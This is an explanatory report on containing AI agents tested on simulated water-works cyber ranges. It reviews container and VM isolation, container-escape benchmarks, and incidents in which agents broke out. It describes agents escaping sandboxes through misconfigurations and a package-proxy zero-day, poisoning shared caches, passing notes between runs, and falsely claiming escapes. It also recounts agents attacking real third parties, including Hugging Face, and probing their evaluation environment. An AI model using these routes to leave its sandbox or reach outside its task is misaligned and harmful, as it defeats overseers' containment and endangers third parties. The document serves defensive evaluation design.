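# Isolating Simulated Critical Infrastructure from AI Agents That Can Escape Containers

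## Simulated infrastructure networks, containers and the boundaries between them

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attack and defence. AI laboratories and government institutes now test AI agents on these ranges. The agents are language models that issue commands to a computer, read the results and issue further commands, over many steps without a person intervening. Some ranges imitate a company's office network. Others imitate critical infrastructure, such as a water works or a power plant, where a successful attack on a real one can damage equipment or injure people. Containment is a problem in these tests because the skills an agent uses to break into a simulated network may also let it escape the test.

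A laboratory might tell an agent to take control of the pumps in a simulated water works. The agent's commands run in a container, a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. A few more containers simulate the water company's office computers and control system. All of them run on one laboratory server, the host, which also downloads software from a package repository, connects to the service that runs the language model, and holds a login for the laboratory's cloud account. The agent's task concerns only the water works, but whether its actions stay there depends on what separates its container from everything else the host can reach.

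The water works, real or simulated, is an example of operational technology (OT), meaning computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual parts. A sensor measures something such as the level in a tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a target value and adjusts a pump or valve. Staff watch the process and can change the target on an operator screen. A data historian stores the readings, and engineers use an engineering workstation to reprogram the PLC. In a typical control centre, these machines share one local network, which is connected to the pumping stations by radio or long-distance lines. Many modern plants also link the control network to the company's office network so that managers can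 follow production. This link gives an attacker who starts from an office computer a path to the control network, so a realistic range has to simulate both networks.

Laboratories run such tests to find out what a model can do before its public release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, also wants to know whether someone could misuse a model for cyberattacks. It therefore tests under deliberately permissive conditions, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It has given agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and has switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour in the public product. This is sound for measurement, because if a filter stops the model halfway, the low score doesn't show what the model would do for someone who had got round the filter. But the filter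 is also a protection, and without it containment depends more on the sandbox, the whole restricted environment in which the agent's code runs.

### How a container isolates

On Linux, a container is a combination of several features of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files, devices and network connections for every other program. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Amazon Web Services, describes the main ones. Namespaces give the processes in a container their own lists of processes, users and network interfaces, hiding the host's. A changed root directory gives them their own tree of files. Control groups cap the processor time and memory they can use, so that a runaway program cannot take what other programs need. A filter limits their system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process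 or send data. *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers* (Grattafiori, 2016) adds two restrictions on privilege. The container's administrator account gets only some of the usual powers, and mandatory access control imposes further rules from outside the container.

The weak point is that contained code makes system calls to the same kernel that enforces all of this. The developers of gVisor, a rival way of isolating programs, describe ordinary contained code as "only one system call away from host compromise". The filter can reduce the number of system calls available but cannot block them all, because programs need some of them to run. According to Agache and colleagues, a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, whereas a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224, plus 52 kinds of device command. Filtering still removes a good share of the risk by blocking rarely used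 parts of the kernel, since one study they cite found only 3% of kernel bugs in the frequently used parts.

Such a filter is hard to write for an AI agent. A web server makes the same few requests repeatedly, so its operator can write a narrow list. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a post from August 2025, points out that evaluators can hardly predict which tools a model will need during a long task. An evaluator who wants a fair test of the agent's skill will tend to leave the list broad.

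Agents can also escape through misconfigured containers, which may be a more likely route than kernel flaws. An operator may start a container in privileged mode, pass it one of the host's devices, or give it access to the control channel of Docker, a widely used container program. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for its testing framework Inspect, warns that any of these can expose the host. It also advises evaluators not to rely on running the agent under an ordinary user account, since a capable model may obtain administrator rights within its container. By default, Inspect does not let a container write to a directory on the host. An agent with that access could rewrite the configuration file for later runs and give the agents in those runs more privileges. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models, when asked to escape, frequently broke out of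 containers with common misconfigurations.

### Putting more between the code and the host

One remedy is to place a second kernel between the contained code and the host's kernel, as gVisor does in software. gVisor's central component, the Sentry, reimplements the Linux kernel's interface and runs as an ordinary program. When a sandboxed process requests its own identification number, the Sentry intercepts the request and returns the number from its own table, without involving the host's kernel. For requests that need the host, the Sentry makes system calls itself, from a short permitted list. This list excludes creating new network connections on the host unless the operator turns on host networking. The Sentry can open files on the host itself only if a setting called directfs is on. Otherwise, a slightly more privileged helper process opens the files that the operator has allowed and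 passes them to the Sentry. An attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The drawbacks are some loss of speed and reduced compatibility, because the sandbox lacks any kernel feature that gVisor's developers have not rewritten.

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel, run by a host program called the hypervisor with help from the processor. Code inside the VM can use every feature of that kernel, or even take it over, without reaching the host, because the design treats the inner kernel as untrusted. The hypervisor remains exposed, especially the code that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. Agache and colleagues count more than 1.4 million lines of code in QEMU, a program commonly used to imitate these devices. QEMU supports over 40 of them, including sound and video hardware that a server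 workload never uses. KVM, the part of the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel, adds another 120,000 lines.

MicroVMs reduce this attack surface. Firecracker, which Amazon built to run its customers' code, keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It provides little more than network and disk devices, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. A Firecracker microVM starts in less than 125 milliseconds and adds under 5 megabytes of memory, so speed and memory use are now much weaker reasons to prefer containers to VMs. Firecracker also has a wrapper, the jailer, which limits the hypervisor program to 24 system calls, so an attacker who took over that program through a faulty device would still be inside a narrow sandbox. Before Firecracker, Amazon used containers to separate the functions of a single customer but always put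 different customers in different VMs.

| Arrangement | What it shares with its surroundings | What must fail for an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel and hardware, and any files, devices or networks that the operator passes in | The host's kernel, the container software, or one careless setting |
| Container with a user-space kernel (gVisor) | The host's hardware, and its kernel through a short list of calls | The Sentry, and then the host's kernel |
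| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The host's hardware, KVM and a handful of simulated devices | KVM, or a simulated device and then the jailer |
| Full VM | The host's hardware, the hypervisor and often dozens of simulated devices | The hypervisor or one of its simulated devices |
| Separate physical machine | Only the cables, storage media, accounts and management tools that people attach to it | One of those links |

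The order of the rows is only a rough guide for ordinary configurations. gVisor's developers call VMs the gold standard in their introduction, but in gVisor's *Security Model* they decline to rank VMs against gVisor. They argue that a VM's safety depends on how much host code its devices expose, and that the program that emulates those devices often runs unsandboxed. They have a product to defend, but their argument is right. A full VM with every optional device enabled can give an attacker more to exploit than a carefully configured gVisor sandbox.

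Sharing a processor always leaves a further gap, because programs on the same chip can sometimes infer one another's data from timing and other physical traces, without making any forbidden request. Neither gVisor nor a hypervisor stops this by itself. Agache and colleagues recommend, among other measures, switching off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at once. An agent test should therefore keep valuable secrets off the host.

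### Host, network and scope

The barriers described above separate code from the machine it runs on, which is only part of containment. gVisor's developers note that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if they can reach an exploitable service over the network, and warn that "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". It helps to distinguish three boundaries. The host boundary determines whether the agent's code can reach the underlying machine. The network boundary determines what the code can contact, directly or through an indirect path (a permitted service that can reach further than the agent may). The scope boundary is the limit of what the agent is authorized to touch. An agent has escaped if it gains access to the host, or to a network that its sandbox was meant to deny it. Using existing access to act on systems outside its task is a scope violation,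 which can happen without any barrier failing.

AISI's test of container escape relies on two boundaries of different strength, a deliberately weakened container and the hardened VM around it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), the paper on that test, assumes a motivated, hostile agent that can run commands inside the container. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the VM, a second sandbox with no known flaws.

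Even strong isolation from the host does not restrict an agent's network access, which must be configured separately. A University of Cambridge guide describes a Docker product that runs coding agents in microVMs. The agent cannot see the host's processes, its other containers or any files outside the current project. However, it does have outbound network access, and only a separate policy limits which destinations it can reach.

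An evaluator can easily remove a sandbox's network restrictions by accident. Inspect's standard Docker container has no network access, but a simulated water works needs several machines that communicate with one another, so the evaluator has to write a custom configuration. AISI warns that this replaces the whole standard configuration, including its ban on network access. Docker's own default then applies, which allows outbound connections to the internet. To prevent this, the evaluator must specify an internal network, on which the simulated machines can reach only each other. METR, a research organisation that also tests AI agents, chose a safer default for its own system. Machines in the same task can reach one another, but the evaluator has to name any outside host that the task requires. If the evaluator forgets to name one, the test fails to run properly. Forgetting to specify an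 internal network in Docker is harder to notice, because the test may run normally while connected to the internet.

Even a closed network usually contains a service that connects to systems outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models got out through a package registry proxy, a server that fetches software from outside and keeps copies for machines inside. The models found and exploited a zero-day in the proxy, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Stronger isolation between the agents' code and its host would not have closed this route, because it ran through a service provided for the agents to use.

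In AISI's incident of the same month, by contrast, the agents ran in virtual machines and none tried to break out or attack AISI's systems. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and in the worst case it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The host boundary held and the network boundary worked as configured. Only the scope boundary failed, and it was little more than an expectation, because AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

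Agents can also violate their scope in less dramatic ways. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the safety of the environments in which coding agents run. One of those papers reports that agents took harmless actions nobody had asked for at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. None of the surveyed papers on access control addresses that behaviour. The survey also found that researchers almost never compare isolation systems and permission systems on a common test, and it lists only one paper mainly about controlling egress, the traffic that leaves a sandbox. Range designers will therefore find the most research on the host boundary and on permissions in general, and little on the boundaries that failed in July 2026.

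Information can leak even when all three boundaries hold. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only outside links were internal relays to language models, and asked it to find out where it was. From leftover names in network settings and certificates, the agent identified AISI, inferred an employee's full name and worked out part of the institute's cloud set-up. One permitted request returned the names of more than a thousand models, from which the agent pieced together a history of AISI's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same facts by other means. Learning about the sandbox's surroundings is not an escape, but it is useful for attempting one, and an agent that recognises a test may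 behave differently in it.

### What a leak could damage

The laboratory's own systems are the closest to an escaped agent. Its servers hold unreleased models, research data and passwords for other services, and an agent that reaches one machine may find the means to enter the next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure before the damage spread to Hugging Face, a third party that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Third parties are in a worse position than the laboratory because they have not agreed to the test and do not know that it is running. In AISI's case a barrier was missing, but a cautious human maintainer, a volunteer, examined the malicious code and refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but conceded that it was narrowly avoided in several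 cases.

Unlike an attack on a simulation, an attack on a working plant could cause physical harm. NIST lists changes to commands or alarm thresholds that could wreck equipment or endanger life, false readings that lead operators to take the wrong action, and interference with the safety systems meant to catch such errors. Failures can also spread between systems, since water treatment, for example, depends on electric power. A laboratory's range should not be connected to working infrastructure, and an air gap, the absence of any network connection, would ensure this on the laboratory's side. But a range with internet access has no air gap, and NIST observes that modern OT is much less isolated from the outside world than the systems it replaced.

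An agent that escapes one of these tests could plausibly disrupt real infrastructure, for two reasons. Simulated and real controllers often use the same standard industrial protocols, so a command that stops a simulated pump may well stop a real one. The agent also may not know whether a controller is real. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were still in a fictional scenario when they acted against real people. An agent that has been told to attack a waterworks, and believes everything it meets is part of the exercise, has little reason to spare a real controller.

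### The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit

On 7 August 2025, AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, a set of tools for this problem. Several other testing bodies have adopted parts of it, including METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The toolkit builds on Inspect's design, which keeps the language model outside the sandbox. Inspect also runs outside the sandbox, where it receives the model's request to run a command, sends the command in and collects the result. The sandbox therefore needs no connection to the model, which removes one link that an agent might otherwise abuse.

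The separation has limits. Results flow back out of the sandbox, and AISI acknowledged at the release that a future agent might craft them to attack Inspect's own code. Tools also run partly outside the sandbox. A custom tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, and the sandbox handles only the work that the code explicitly passes to it. A web-search tool reaches the internet even when the container has no network access.

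The toolkit has three plugins for different levels of risk. Docker Compose runs a few containers on one machine and is easy to start with. Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers across many machines, suits larger simulated environments. Proxmox runs full VMs, and AISI intends it for high-risk evaluations. A written protocol helps teams choose among them by dividing isolation into three dimensions. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the model from compromising the host machine, and network isolation controls its contact with outside systems.

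For the simulated water works, the protocol's questions have fairly clear answers. The agent must be able to run code, or there is nothing to measure, so tooling isolation can contribute little. This favours VMs on the host side and an internal network with no route out. In August 2025 AISI said its main current concern was accidental damage to infrastructure, and it listed defences against models that might attack their own sandboxes as future research. The three dimensions fit that current concern well but fit the scope boundary less well, because a list of permitted tools does not settle whom the agent may use them on. For example, an agent with a command line and an internet connection can use them to download a utility its task requires or to write to a stranger.

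## A benchmark of container escape: SandboxEscapeBench

The host boundary is the easiest of the three to test, since a single file on the host can show whether an agent crossed it. In each of SandboxEscapeBench's 18 tasks, an agent gets a command line inside a container with a known weakness and tries to read such a file. Rahul Marchand of the University of Oxford and colleagues at AISI released the benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. The first version of the paper covers nine models. A revision for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds four newer ones, whose scores change the overall results considerably.

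### The attacker, the tasks and the grades

The attacker is a motivated agent that, in most tasks, has administrator rights in its container. It can reach both the host and the internet over the network but has no search tool. The prompt presents the work as ethical security research and sets the goal of escaping from a container, without naming the weakness. Nobody monitors for intrusions, so the agent has no need to hide. An attempt ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor, side-channel attacks on the processor, and attempts to persuade staff to help. These assumptions favour the attacker, which suits a cyber range, where the evaluator has already told the agent to attack.

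The tasks cover three layers of the software around a container. Four concern orchestration software such as Kubernetes, which manages containers. Eight concern the runtime, which sets up each container on its host, and six concern the host's kernel. Marchand and colleagues chose weaknesses that occur in practice and already had public, working attack code, so no task requires the agent to discover a new weakness. Eight of the 18 tasks involve configuration mistakes, and the other ten involve software flaws that became public between 2016 and 2024.

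Each task has a difficulty grade from 1 to 5, based on how long it would take a security professional who knows container escapes. The three tasks at grade 1 are obvious misconfigurations that would take under ten minutes. The three at grade 2 would take up to half an hour. The seven at grade 3 need specific knowledge or several steps, and would take between half an hour and two hours. The two at grade 4 and three at grade 5 involve complex flaws, but their estimated times are no longer than those of the slowest grade 3 tasks. One expert set the grades, and two more graded the tasks independently for the revision. The three experts' grades for a task never differed by more than two, but any two experts gave the same grade to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks.

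In the first round, nine models had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The models were three Claude 4.5 models from Anthropic, four from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Of the 810 planned attempts, 760 ran to completion. Many attempts cost about one dollar, so an attacker who fails can easily afford to try again.

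### A sandbox inside a sandbox

On an ordinary host, an agent that passed the test would gain control of the laboratory's machine. To avoid this, Marchand and colleagues run the whole test inside a VM. Inspect first creates the VM, either on the evaluator's machine or in Amazon's cloud. The set-up then places the secret file, called the flag, in the VM's file system and starts Docker or Kubernetes there. Docker or Kubernetes then starts the container with its planted weakness. When the model issues a command, a custom tool passes it through the VM into the container.

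The VM is the container's host. An agent that escapes the container can read the flag and submit it, and Inspect checks whether the text matches exactly. The VM still separates the escaped agent from the machine that runs Inspect. Testing an old kernel flaw requires a host with an old kernel, which the researchers can run inside a VM without weakening the real machine.

The exact match matters because some models reported escapes that never happened. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 70% of the failed attempts that the researchers examined, and it submitted 55 wrong flags in one attempt. A grader that relied on the agent's account would have counted many of these failures as escapes.

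During development, the outer layer had faults of its own, and models found four unplanned routes to the flag. In two, the agent logged in to the VM remotely from the container, using the VM software's default credentials, which still worked. In the other two, it used a known kernel flaw other than the planted one. The researchers closed all four routes, and they now read the transcripts of successful attempts to check how the agent got out. No agent left the VM by these routes. But the two remote logins needed no flaw in the container, and a range builder in a hurry could easily forget to change default credentials.

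The design protects the host but leaves the network open. In one of the login cases, the model fetched the key it needed from a public website. The VM would not have stopped an agent from attacking an outside system. A laboratory reusing this design for a simulated waterworks should keep the nested VM but replace the network settings.

### Scores by model and difficulty

The table gives the share of successful attempts reported in the revised paper. The four newer models had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit.

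| Model | Token limit | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
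| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.5 million | 93% | 53% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 million | 80% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
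| GPT-5-nano | 2.5 million | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

At grade 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved the same three tasks in at least four of five attempts and never solved the other four, so their 41% average is a poor estimate of the chance that either model solves any particular task. The March version reported no success above grade 3, but the revision reports that Opus 4.5 solved one kernel task in two of five attempts.

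Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed at grade 4, and it did far better at grade 5. Human working time is evidently a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Both grade 4 tasks involve orchestration, while two of the three grade 5 tasks involve kernel flaws. One possible reason for the difference is that models learned published kernel attacks in training, whereas the orchestration tasks require them to work out how several services on the host interact, but the paper does not test this.

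A low score can also reflect reluctance. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and the researchers suggest that a change in training may have reduced its skill as an agent. Their transcripts support reluctance as an explanation at least as strongly. GPT-5.2 refused 3 of the 18 tasks near the start, and in 92% of its failures it stopped working before its tokens ran out. The Claude models in the first round never stopped early. A more persuasive prompt might raise GPT-5.2's score, so a defender should treat its 27% as a minimum.

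A higher token limit also raises the score. In the first round, each tenfold increase in the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the larger limit probably explains some of the gap between the two rounds. The researchers also ran the first-round tasks with a hint that named the weakness. The hint doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but hardly changed GPT-5's. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, it helped both models considerably, so the main obstacle early on seems to be finding the weakness.

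With 100 million tokens, the agents often broke the test environment, which stopped responding in 75 failed attempts. In 18 of these, the VM crashed, typically after an attack on its kernel. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with a broken environment, so none of them is evidence that the container could hold the model. If the container had run directly on a laboratory's server instead of in a VM, a failed attack on the kernel could have crashed the server and stopped every other test on it.

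### The weaknesses and the checks they imply

Grouping the tasks by type of weakness gives a checklist for configuring a container. Each percentage below is the average of the published rates for the tasks in a group. The percentages cover the two strongest models of the first round and the strongest model of the second.

| Weakness (number of tasks) | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview | Check before a run |
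|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container in privileged mode (1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Run no privileged containers |
| Host's control socket inside the container (1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Keep the socket out, and do not offer the same control over the network |
| Writable host directory (1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Mount no host directories; if one is unavoidable, make it narrow and read-only |
| Excessive administrator powers (3) | 93% | 100% | 93% | Remove all special powers, then restore only those the task needs |
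| View of the host's processes (1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Give the container its own process list |
| Orchestration account with too many rights (1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Give the container no login to the orchestration system |
| Outdated container runtime (2) | 0% | 0% | 80% | Update the runtime before each series of runs |
| Outdated orchestration software (3) | 0% | 0% | 53% | Update it, and secure even those services that only the host should reach |
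| Outdated kernel (5) | 20% | 24% | 84% | Keep the kernel current, or give the agent a kernel of its own |

The first six rows cover the eight configuration mistakes, which the large models of 2025 already exploited almost every time, so newer models had little room to improve. The newer models did improve on outdated software, where the average over the ten tasks rose from 12% for Opus 4.5 to 74% for Mythos Preview. In early 2026 an evaluator could perhaps have put off a kernel update and relied on the model failing to exploit the outdated kernel, but that is no longer sensible.

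Programs send commands to Docker through a file called the control socket, so a container with access to it can start another container that has full access to the host. Laboratories do make this kind of mistake. OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model, which Marchand and colleagues cite, describes a security exercise in which the model found Docker's control service unintentionally exposed on the evaluation host. The model used the service to start containers and read protected files.

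*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, has a similar list. Its hardened container has no orchestration login, no special privileges, no administrator account and a read-only main file system, and it runs on gVisor or in a lightweight VM. The design also limits resources, identifies the software image exactly so that nobody can swap its contents unnoticed, and starts every session in a fresh sandbox. Fresh sandboxes matter for ranges because files that one agent leaves behind could help the next.

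Limits on privilege are especially important because a container's basic mechanisms do little alone. Lin and colleagues (2018), whom the benchmark paper also cites, measured how many privilege-escalation attacks each set of defences stopped. Namespaces and control groups alone blocked about 22%. Restricted administrator powers, filters on system calls and mandatory access control blocked about 68%. An evaluator who relaxes these restrictions to give the agent more freedom therefore removes the more effective part of the protection.

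### Containers without a planted flaw

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a deliberately planted vulnerability, so the scores measure whether an agent can find and exploit a known flaw. They don't show whether a well-configured container would hold. In March, Marchand and colleagues concluded that correctly configured, up-to-date containers were still adequate for the models of the time, because no model had found a new flaw. This is weak evidence, since an agent that can escape through a planted flaw has little reason to use tokens looking for an unknown one. Their practical advice to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default is more cautious and sounder.

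An earlier set of tests, Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, did include an intact container. Eight of its 15 tasks concern escape, three concern sending data out through network filters, and four concern finding planted passwords and keys. To pass an escape task, the agent must write a specified text to a file on the host, which is a stricter condition than reading one. Seven of the escape tasks contain a planted misconfiguration. With prompts that hinted at the method, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini each solved the same five, and GPT-4o-mini needed less than two minutes for each. All three models failed the same two tasks, but one of these failures is weak evidence of their ability because the container lacked files needed to build the attack.

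The eighth escape task uses Docker's default configuration with no planted weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did not escape, and no other model has a published result on this task.

Gemini also passed all three network tasks, which test network restrictions that SandboxEscapeBench hardly tests. One task routes traffic through a proxy with a list of permitted sites, and another blocks outgoing traffic but leaves the name-lookup service available. Scoring is based on whether the secret appears in the agent's output, so an agent might pass by printing the secret without sending it anywhere. The tasks are more useful for testing one's own filters. Inspect Evals also lets users run the escape tasks against their own container configuration.

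The small number of attempts in SandboxEscapeBench limits what a score of zero can show. After five failures in five attempts, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result) still runs from 0% to 43%. A model that could break a given container in 40% of attempts would fail five times in a row about 8% of the time. Five attempts are enough to show that a weakness is dangerous, but too few to show that a container is safe. The paper also warns against ruling out a weakness because no attempt succeeded within a given token limit. Any estimate of the probability of escape has to allow for this uncertainty.

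Another reason for caution is that every model in the table is older than Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic was already testing by November 2026. OpenAI's models had also found a zero-day in a package proxy in July. Defenders can therefore no longer assume that an agent knows only published flaws, even if models have not yet found new ones in container software.

### Results against stronger isolation

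Edera, a company that sells VM-based isolation for Kubernetes, assessed its own product against the 18 scenarios and published the results as *Container Escape Benchmark*. The product gives each workload a small VM with its own kernel. Edera reports that the product blocked 16 scenarios, mitigated one and remained exposed to one. The company ran 14 of the scenarios on a working cluster. It assessed the other four without running them, because they depend on a kernel version or a runtime component that the product does not contain.

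Edera's headline of zero escapes leaves out the exposed scenario, in which the operator mounts the host's files into the VM. Edera's testers could read and change files on the host through that mount. They fairly call this the operator's mistake, but several other weaknesses in the benchmark are also operator mistakes. Edera also argues that the shared kernel, not misconfiguration, is the root cause of every escape in the benchmark. Its own result contradicts this, because a second kernel does not protect files that the operator has shared with the VM. Some of the blocked scenarios show only that the vulnerable software was absent, which an updated container would also achieve.

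In a more interesting, open-ended trial, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights in a privileged VM, along with its product's design documents and answers to the model's questions, and told it to reach a file on the host. Edera ruled out only host mounts. The model worked for days, examined the interfaces between VM and hypervisor, and failed. This result supports putting a VM around the agent, and the trial avoids the benchmark's main limitation because nobody had planted a flaw. But it is a single trial, run by the company that sells the product, on a model that Mythos Preview clearly outperforms in the table. VMs in general can also be attacked, and the benchmark paper cites Xiao and colleagues (2023), who broke the isolation of containers based on microVMs.

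safety-research's *AgentEscapeBench* has a design better suited to this question. It asks models to write working attacks on real sandbox technologies, among them Docker, Firecracker and the sandbox inside the Chromium browser. The model works in a disposable VM, and a fresh VM then runs the finished attack to verify it. This separates the final check from anything that the model changed while it was working, and the results compare each model with each kind of sandbox. A laboratory choosing between gVisor and a microVM needs that comparison, which a set of weak Docker containers cannot provide.

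### Agents that nobody asked to escape

Agents in SandboxEscapeBench are instructed to escape, so the benchmark cannot show how often an agent would escape unasked. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) studied that question at Anthropic, using the company's own Claude models, in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish the task. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the test has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, which range from light separation to full VMs. Like SandboxEscapeBench, Siren runs inside an outer sandbox.

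Four recent models looked or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they went on to use what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow, compared with 12.7% and 25.8% for two earlier models. Anthropic warns that these rates do not estimate behaviour in real use. It also often detected that models suspected a test, in 67% of scenarios for Sonnet 5.5, and cannot tell whether this made them more careful.

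The lower figures are weak evidence that a cyber range would be safe, because Siren's tasks are ordinary system administration, whereas an agent on a range is told to break into things. The motivated attacker in SandboxEscapeBench is therefore a better guide to how strong the barriers should be. Siren's remedies are still worth copying. A description of the sandbox with six rules, including bans on reading the host's files and on using credentials unrelated to the task, reduced attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. Infobae reports that another measure, a tool the model can use to report a fault in its sandbox, lowered the rate of such attempts by 7 to 33 percentage points. On a range, the rules would have to name the simulated machines that the agent may attack, since a general ban on breaking in would make the exercise impossible.

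## OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face through a shared package server, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox without being asked to and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task names a vulnerability in an existing program, and the agent must write a working attack that uses it. As proof, the agent submits a flag that it should be able to read only by breaking into the program. Unlike a cyber range, ExploitGym does not simulate a whole network, but OpenAI ran it under similar conditions, with the agents instructed to attack and the public product's filters switched off.

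Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One is a technical report from OpenAI that covers events from the spring onwards. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment.

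OpenAI set the review's scope, which excluded its safeguards, its response and the claims in its own report. Nearly all the material dates from July 7 to 13. The reviewers had far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk called that analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened before July 7 and for why the safeguards failed.

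### Separate containers and a shared server

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python and a way to install software. It controlled network access separately from the container, with rules that varied by type of work. The ExploitGym runs had no direct internet access and got their software through the package proxy, an internal server that ran JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI chose this design to reduce contact with the outside and make installation more reliable.

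The server needed internet access to fetch packages. The ban on internet access applied to the agent's container but not to the server, which carried out the agent's requests. An agent that could choose which addresses the server fetched would therefore have the server's network access.

Many runs, though in separate containers, also used the same server and storage under one shared credential. Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity, as Wijk and colleagues point out, so an agent could see which files other runs had requested. An agent could also write entries that other agents would read.

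Other shared services carry the same risks. For some runs, OpenAI provided a web cache, which let agents read internet pages under central controls. In May, agents in one such run used the cache, along with Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, to set up their own relay on Hugging Face's public hosting service. In July, an agent replaced a trusted benchmark image in the package server's cache with its own version to try to get the machine it was supposed to attack to load it. OpenAI found no sign that any run loaded the replacement. An evaluator should check where every shared service can connect, including name lookup, image stores and log collectors, and whether one run can leave data there for another.

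### Early warnings, April to July

The table shows the state of the boundaries at each stage, according to OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosures. Times in this section are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event | Boundaries | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 to May 13 | Agents in training leave files, then notes to one another, on the package server | Separation between runs failed; an attempt to reach the internet through the server failed too | OpenAI reports no alert |
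| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server | Network boundary failed | An internal OpenAI team, at about that time |
| June 26–27 | ExploitGym agents become administrators of the server; a port sweep follows | The permitted service failed | A monitoring tool; responders let the run continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' traffic brings the server down | OpenAI closed the route by taking the server offline | OpenAI's monitoring, on July 5 |
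| July 7–8 | Tests resume with a rebuilt server, and agents reach the internet again | Network boundary and separation between runs failed again | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 9 | Two agents break out of their containers into the surrounding VM | Container failed; the block on direct internet access held, but the server offered a way round it | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's internal systems failed; its public models and software packages stayed intact | Hugging Face |
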